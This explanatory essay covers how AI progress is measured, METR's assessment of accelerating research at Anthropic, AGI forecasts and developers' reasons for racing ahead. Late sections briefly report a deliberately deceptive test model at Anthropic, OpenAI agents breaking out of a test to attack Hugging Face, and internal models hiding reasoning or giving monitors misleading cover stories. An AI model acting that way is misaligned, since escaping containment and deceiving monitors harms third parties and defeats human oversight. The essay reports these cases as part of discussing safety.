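Epoch AI measures the pace of progress without timing anyone. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, using a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method, item response theory, places models and benchmarks on a single scale. In its basic form:

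Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model should score 50% when its ability equals the difficulty, 88% when *a*(*C* − *D*) is 2, and 12% when *a*(*C* − *D*) is −2. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

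By this measure, progress sped up well before AI could do much research. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the previous two, and that the change came in April 2024. In a separate analysis, it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including the index and METR's time horizon. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with rewards to work through a problem before answering.

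The index has no natural unit, so saying that it is growing "twice as fast" assumes that a point near the top represents as much progress as a point near the bottom. It also compares models with one another rather than with people, so it can't show when a model reaches human level. Two models with the same score may have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Anthropic's models were better at software engineering and worse at math than their overall scores suggested. The two models with the highest scores also fell short in Hong's test of everyday work at Epoch.

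### Growth in computing power

Epoch also estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

The capacity to run AI agents has risen faster, because newer chips are much better suited to running them. Epoch's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) counts all the chips sold up to mid-2026, and Epoch expects growth to slow. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

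Growth in chip sales slowed at about the time the capabilities index began rising faster, so faster growth in hardware probably didn't cause the acceleration. However, a single developer can increase its own training compute faster than the world's chip supply grows.

### Progress inside Anthropic

Public models show progress only after a delay, since developers use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its unreleased models. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of AI use, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

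METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which covers about 300 models and uses mostly internal benchmarks.

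| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |

The drop to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models is the most awkward result in the table. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would make its progress since then look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledged that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth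 from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but called this estimate very uncertain. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, with AI's contribution growing afterwards.

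Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these figures as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

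Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. These are good reasons to treat the figure of two as the judgment of informed people who saw more than they could publish. It is still better evidence than a company's figures about itself, and METR was willing to contradict Anthropic in public.

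In August, Anthropic published a risk report whose public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

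On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or only expects one. Anthropic said its decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The company reached the same practical conclusion as its critics but did not concede that the acceleration had already happened.

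### Does the slowest step set the pace?

The fear behind all these measurements is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. The main reason to doubt that it will run away is that research has many parts, and speeding up one of them leaves the others as they were. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in the 1960s. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by:

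Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If coding is half of the work and becomes eight times faster, the work as a whole becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8, times faster. Coding then takes up only 11% of the time the work takes, so even instant coding would make the whole at most twice as fast as it was originally.

Estimates from early 2026 are consistent with this. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. If engineering were half the work, overall progress would be about 1.2 times faster. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either. METR's finding of 2 times was well above these predictions.

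Amdahl's formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they can change it. A researcher who can produce code with little effort might run five rough experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used this idea to interpret Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code. If the code was as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model Kwa tried implied that each researcher was more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

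The discussion under Kwa's post considers the opposite case, in which nothing can replace the half of the job that isn't coding. Sensible staff would then at most double their code output, because they would have no use for more. An eightfold increase would mean either that coding had been at least seven-eighths of the job or that much of the new code had little value. The second explanation is plausible because AI agents sometimes write 300 lines of code where 40 would do.

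METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, 2026) also tried to measure the effect directly. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. This was a small pilot, and AI is at its best on clearly defined tasks like this one, with easily measured results. But the gain comes on top of whatever Opus 4.6 already provided.

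AI can also speed up work more than it raises the work's value. When METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI, the median answer was that it made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. When asked what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, OpenAI's researchers gave median answers of 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. They evidently don't think compute is the only limit on their progress.

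### Who chooses the experiments?

If AI can write code and run experiments, people are left to decide which experiments are worth running. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude is at least as good as skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in its judgment about goals.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this judgment on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent did all the programming, so coding skill made no difference. Efficiency was defined as the progress made with a given amount of computing power. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best models of that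 month were well behind the best experts.

A researcher who is 2.3 times as efficient can get the same result with about 43% of the computing power. AI with good judgment about experiments would therefore ease a shortage of chips as well as a shortage of researchers. However, the tasks came with set goals. This may be why the result looks so different from METR's, in which models failed to come up with useful new tests of AI. Choosing the next experiment towards a known goal seems much easier for models than choosing a goal.

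METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, which makes the finding hard to check.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions: how soon AI will do all of AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson takes the report as strong evidence that full automation is closer. On the second question, a doubling of pace that came mostly from extra research labour rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress later, since training a large model takes weeks however well it is designed.

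Whether the process accelerates depends on how much each generation of AI speeds up research and how much more work the next generation takes. Suppose each generation makes research 1.5 times faster, but the next takes 1.3 times as much work because the easy ideas are gone. If the first generation took six months, the next takes about 5.2 and the one after that 4.5, and the intervals keep shrinking. If each generation needs 1.8 times as much work instead, the intervals lengthen to 7.2 and then 8.6 months, even though AI is doing more of the research each time. METR's report suggests that the speedup has been larger than most people thought. The increase in work is much harder to measure, because recent progress also came from new training methods, and nobody knows how many more of those there are to find.

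## What experts and forecasters expect

Forecasts of when AI will match people at everything run from next year to the next century, partly because people ask the question in different ways. In April 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues compared the main forecasting methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The latest large survey of researchers had a median in the 2040s, meaning respondents as a group saw a 50% chance by then. Prediction platforms and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expected artificial general intelligence within one to four years.

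The forecasts from all the methods had moved towards earlier dates over five years. Sarma and colleagues consider this a stronger signal because the methods are independent. That independence is only partial, though, since researchers, forecasters and model builders all watched the same product launches and could read one another's predictions.

### Surveys of researchers

The largest survey is now mainly of historical interest. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. The median date was 2047 for unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

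An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast dates for the two should nearly coincide, yet they are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues suggest that automating all labour requires economic deployment as well as ability. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

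More likely, people answer with whatever the question brings to mind. "Every task" may make them think of the kind of thing AI keeps getting better at, while "every occupation" may make them think of surgeons and plumbers. Sarma and colleagues report that a question's framing can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years for the same milestone, for example when researchers ask for the year in which the chance reaches 50% instead of the chance by a given year. The wording alone therefore gives a median of 2047 a margin of error of decades.

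The answers were also unstable over time. A year earlier, respondents to a similar survey had given 2060 for every task and 2164 for every occupation. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. In 2023, respondents as a group gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, so they had not ruled out the short timelines that now get most of the attention.

*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of 475 AI researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025 thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because a researcher could hold that view and still expect AGI soon from new training methods.

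### Panels and prediction platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to survey the same people repeatedly over three years. The panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy. It also includes superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and members of the public.

LEAP describes concrete outcomes instead of using the word AGI. In its "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. In its "slow" scenario, AI is little more than a useful assistant. In the first results, published in November 2025, experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance on average and the slow one 28%, leaving about half for something in between. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and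 where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. The panel as a whole expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. Each requires a single system to pass four tests:

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
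| Language or knowledge | 90% on a hard set of Winograd questions, which test what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU |
| Mathematics or programming | The 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, with few SAT papers in its training data | 90% on interview-level programming problems, counting only first answers |
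| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts based on thresholds like these had dropped from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, or roughly 2030. But it isn't clear what that date refers to. Frontier models can pass the exams, so the remaining requirements for "general" AI are mainly the long Turing test, which someone has to organise, and assembling the model car, which takes good robot hands. A system could automate most office work but be unable to assemble the car, or pass all four tests but be unable to run a project for a month.

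### How a trend becomes a date

Forecasters can also pick a trend and calculate when it will reach a chosen level. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a model as capable as a person, and when a developer could afford it. Cotra considered several estimates, including one based on the computation a brain does while growing up and one based on the computation involved in evolving brains. The largest was more than a billion times the smallest, so the date depended mostly on how Cotra weighted them. Cotra's median date was about 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040.

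The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has used a simpler trend. Its milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August 2026 the project published a calculation that uses only three numbers: how many times faster AI makes programmers now (*u*), how many months the gain, *u* − 1, takes to double (*d*), and the speed-up an automated coder would provide (*U*).

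Months to go = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a speed-up of 2 times now, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 times at the end. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one number at a time shows which matters most:

| Inputs | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
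| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated coder gives a 32-fold speed-up | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present speed-up is only 1.04 times | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The date here hardly depends on how the milestone is defined, but it can move by two years depending on the size of the present speed-up. The evidence on that speed-up is poor. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 4 times, while Kokotajlo used METR's experiment with programmers to set a rough lower bound of 1.04 times.

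The project's older method was far more sensitive to its inputs. It extrapolated METR's time horizon until tasks were long enough to imply an automated coder. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa points out that one of the model's 33 inputs could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049. This input sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last.

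Suppose the horizon has to double 15 times and the next doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, the total is five years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is about two years and eight months, and if each takes 10% more, it is over ten and a half years. After three doublings, the faster and slower paths are each only about a month off the steady one, so a forecaster with a short run of data can't tell which path AI is on.

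Kwa's own model has eight inputs and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that AI never automates quite all of AI research and that the remaining human work limits overall progress. Even so, its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. That date depends most on how quickly further improvements get harder to find and how much more capable AI has to become to automate the next part of the work. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and describes the input values as educated guesses. It is best used as a check on the bigger model, because it drops the most speculative assumptions and still gives a date in the early 2030s.

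### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The AI Futures Project is best known for "AI 2027", a scenario it published in April 2025. In the story, AI agents take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and progress accelerates until AI far exceeds human ability. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explains in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Adding detail makes any story less likely to happen in full. If each of five events has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all five happen is only 33%. The story's overall timeline matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began, but by publication it was faster than the authors' medians.

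Their forecasts have since gone in both directions:

| Date of forecast | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario: automated coding, then superintelligence, in 2027 |
| Around January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029, and the project's date for superintelligence is 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
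| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. It means a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In November the authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

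When Kokotajlo first pushed back his dates in late 2025, Marcus, a critic of the forecast, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), drawing on *The Guardian*, quotes the risk expert Malcolm Murray as saying that many people had lengthened their timelines that year because AI's abilities were so uneven. Voss reported the delay to 2034 as news in October 2026, after the project had already shortened its forecasts.

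METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the November revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues then made a new forecast in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates for the superhuman researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group also kept only the simulated futures from their model in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7 times, which gave a median date of February 2027. When they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date was later because the growth was less steep.

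The filtering is reasonable if the model is basically sound and the real outcome is one to which it gave a very low probability, but such a result is also a reason to doubt the model. The forecasters looked for errors and reached no firm conclusion. Their methods also rely on much of the same evidence, mainly METR's estimate and Anthropic's accounts of its own work. If overall progress has sped up by only 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, much of the case for 2027 disappears.

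Apparent agreement had misled the project before. In August, Kokotajlo became more confident because extrapolations from coding speed, company revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date. He had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They abandoned the forecast within three months.

Other people who take the METR report seriously are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are treating a real possibility as the expected outcome. Naam goes further, arguing from the task lengths recorded inside OpenAI and Google that such forecasts are badly wrong.

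People with the same evidence and model can still disagree. In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged over the years, even though the two work on them together. The reply called this "somewhat concerning".

### Forecasts that have come due

Early forecasts of AI progress were much too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. Two years later, Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues later collected predictions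 going back to 1950 and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. They also found that experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts.

Specialists still make this kind of error about whole jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, whose work includes much more than reading scans.

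Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on specific tests. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected a top score of about 13% by mid-2022, but the best model scored 50%.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament comparing experts with general forecasters known as superforecasters. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced scores at the gold-medal level. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

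Both groups therefore expected too little progress, and the general forecasters were further off. Superforecasters tend to start from how often things have happened before, which works well for elections and wars but badly when a technology suddenly speeds up. However, anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have got all four benchmarks wrong for the same reason, so the benchmarks provide less evidence than four independent tests would.

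LEAP's experts have already made a similar mistake. In 2025, their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and AI did so in 2026.

Forecasters who expected fast progress have made errors in both directions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. In August, the AI Futures Project judged that the scenario was roughly right that Chinese models would be six months behind, but wrong that China would by then have merged its AI projects into one national effort. The speed-up of AI research was also well behind schedule, though METR's report put this same measure ahead of schedule three months later.

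Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* records another underestimate. Its author had expected AI's time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's usual tasks, but it turned out to be around 20 times as long.

People have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would improve on well-defined tests and overestimate how soon machines would do everything or replace a whole profession. This is a reason to trust short timelines more for AI research, where experiments give measurable results, than for all human work. It is also a reason to be wary when these forecasts move from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that can do every white-collar job, because no forecast of that kind has yet come true.

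### Who makes the forecasts

Company leaders know the most about unreleased models, but predicting short timelines also helps them raise money and recruit staff. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI, meaning systems at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction but argues that it was unlikely to come true. OpenAI's Sam Altman has been more careful. HotNews.ro reports that in 2025 he described building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as an internal goal and said OpenAI might fail completely.

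Marcus considers scenarios like "AI 2027" practically marketing for AI companies, even when outsiders write them. They may well have that effect, but money is a poor explanation of their writers' motives. When Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027", left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this put about $2 million of his shares at risk.

Companies do not always gain by exaggerating. METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated the speed-up. A company may talk up future progress to investors but be slow to admit that its current models have passed a limit it set for itself.

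Selection affects the independent forecasts as well. About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and those who did may have had stronger views about AGI than those who didn't. Most people who spend months modelling when AI will take over research already thought it might happen soon. The reputations of Marcus and other prominent sceptics depend on it not happening soon. Asking more people would not remove these biases, so forecasts that can be checked within a year or two are more useful than another median forecast for 2040.

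The dates also rest on assumptions that headlines usually leave out. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. The AI Futures Project said in August that its forecasts assume AI development will go as fast as technically feasible. Its 2027 date is therefore a forecast of what developers could build if nobody slows them down, and the group published it with a call for the industry to pause.

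## The reasons developers give

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 10% to 25%, according to NDTV. In 2023 he and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have since built far more powerful systems. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson writes that AI leaders talk as if they want the world to force them to slow down, but work as if they want to go faster. These leaders have explained why they keep building more powerful systems in essays and founding documents, and a lawsuit has made some of their private statements public.

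### Cures, abundance and a genie

Amodei says he has worked on AI for 12 years because it could greatly improve human life. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, speed up economic growth and strengthen democracy. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago.

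Slow drug trials, which Kapoor and colleagues gave as an example of a bottleneck, could delay those cures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, so one discovered today would reach patients in about 2034. He wants regulators to accept computer simulations in place of some experiments.

Other leaders have made broader promises. NDTV quotes Sam Altman as saying "we are close to creating a genie that can grant any wish". Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, speaks of a "universal high income". In a July 2025 letter, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them pursue their own goals, create things and be better friends. He contrasted this with a future in which a central system does all valuable work and people live on what it produces.

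These are promises that AI will do whatever people want, but people want incompatible things. Two firms can't both win the same contract, and some people will want AI to carry out a cyberattack. In Zuckerberg's version, people choose their own goals, but that doesn't settle what happens when those goals conflict. Amodei also admits that AI may cause lasting job losses despite everyone's efforts. In that case, most people would share in the abundance only if governments arranged it.

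The main objection is that the public never agreed to the gamble. NDTV's article argues that the choice should be made more democratically. Amodei agrees that society must have a say and argues that slower progress would allow time for it, but companies still largely decide how fast to proceed.

Supporters of speed can reply that people who die of a disease during a delay didn't choose the delay either. A rough calculation can weigh those deaths against the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 40 million of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would result in 40 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by half a percentage point would save the same number on average. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore accept the delay if a year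 of safety work would bring it below 9.5%.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so by his own reasoning the benefits of AI are a reason to slow down. A person with a terminal illness might reasonably disagree, which is one reason it matters who decides how fast to proceed.

### Building dangerous systems to make them safe

Developers also say that they can't learn to control powerful AI without building it. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described how Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was working in 2023 on a version of Claude that would appear helpful while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to know whether standard training with human feedback would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, thought it might, because simple deception is inefficient.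 To find out, the team needed a model that was good enough at deceiving people.

OpenAI applies similar reasoning to its products. It releases a model, learns from the problems and fixes them in the next one, an approach it calls "iterative deployment".

The argument that safety researchers need more powerful models to study is stronger for some models than for others. Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight. If he is right, safety researchers already have plenty to study, and the argument no longer supports rushing to build the next model.

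The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years, rejects the argument for building the most powerful systems. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues write that they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. They want governments to prevent anyone from building it. Car makers can learn from crash tests because the engineers survive the crash, but if an AI system had already taken control, nobody could fix the next version.

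Developers can answer that problems appear in weaker systems first, which gives people warning. In summer 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, and the incident persuaded Amodei and others that the industry needed to slow down.

The disagreement is largely about whether dangerous behaviour will remain visible while people can still correct it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites a researcher who said that models smarter than people could trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. Mills' sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If that becomes common, a lack of warnings will be much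 less reassuring.

### If it's going to happen anyway

In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He thought it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk was especially worried about DeepMind, which Google owned, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December.

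OpenAI's 2018 charter said the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affected society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. But the company also promised to stop competing and help if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first. A developer that cares only about a good outcome should be willing to do this.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that would put safety first. Amodei calls their strategy a "race to the top". They aim to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, which would force rivals to compete on safety too.

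But any company can argue this way, because each judges for itself how careful it is. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders wanted a safer company than OpenAI. In 2023 Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, started xAI. Each new company added a competitor to the race it said it was worried about.

Anthropic can reply that it has changed what other companies do, or at least what people can ask of them. It let METR study its unreleased models, and Amodei has promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. A company without frontier models could not have made that offer. This is a benefit, but it has to outweigh the competition Anthropic adds, and nobody can observe how fast the industry would have moved without Anthropic.

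David Sacks, who co-chairs President Donald Trump's council of science advisers, objects that if unreleased models are dangerous, companies should slow themselves down instead of asking the government to do it, Business Today reports. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone only lets a less careful competitor get ahead. That explains why a developer would want an agreement, but a company that is sure its next model is unsafe can stop training it without one.

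### The fear of another country getting there first

Amodei also argues that if democracies don't build powerful AI, authoritarian governments will. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", he wrote in an essay covered in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world*, which names China as the country most likely to overtake the United States. He also worries that any government could use an army of drones to carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might refuse. Trump also wants to stay ahead of China, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

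The concern goes back to OpenAI's early years. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans in July 2017 and warned, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Greg Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI be a non-profit until the end of the year, a for-profit company from 2018 and eventually a government project.

Musk's warning also weakens the argument for speed, because if China will obtain whatever American companies develop, faster American progress will help China advance too. Being first is also of little use if nobody can control the result. Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and added that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race.

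Developers can reply that a lead gives them room to be careful, but that is true only if they use it that way. If American models are about six months ahead, as the AI Futures Project judged in August 2026, American companies could together use some of that time to work on safety and still be ahead. Amodei now proposes something similar, though he warns that it would be hard to check whether authoritarian governments were keeping to an agreement. As NDTV notes, nuclear treaties faced the same problem and still slowed the spread of weapons.

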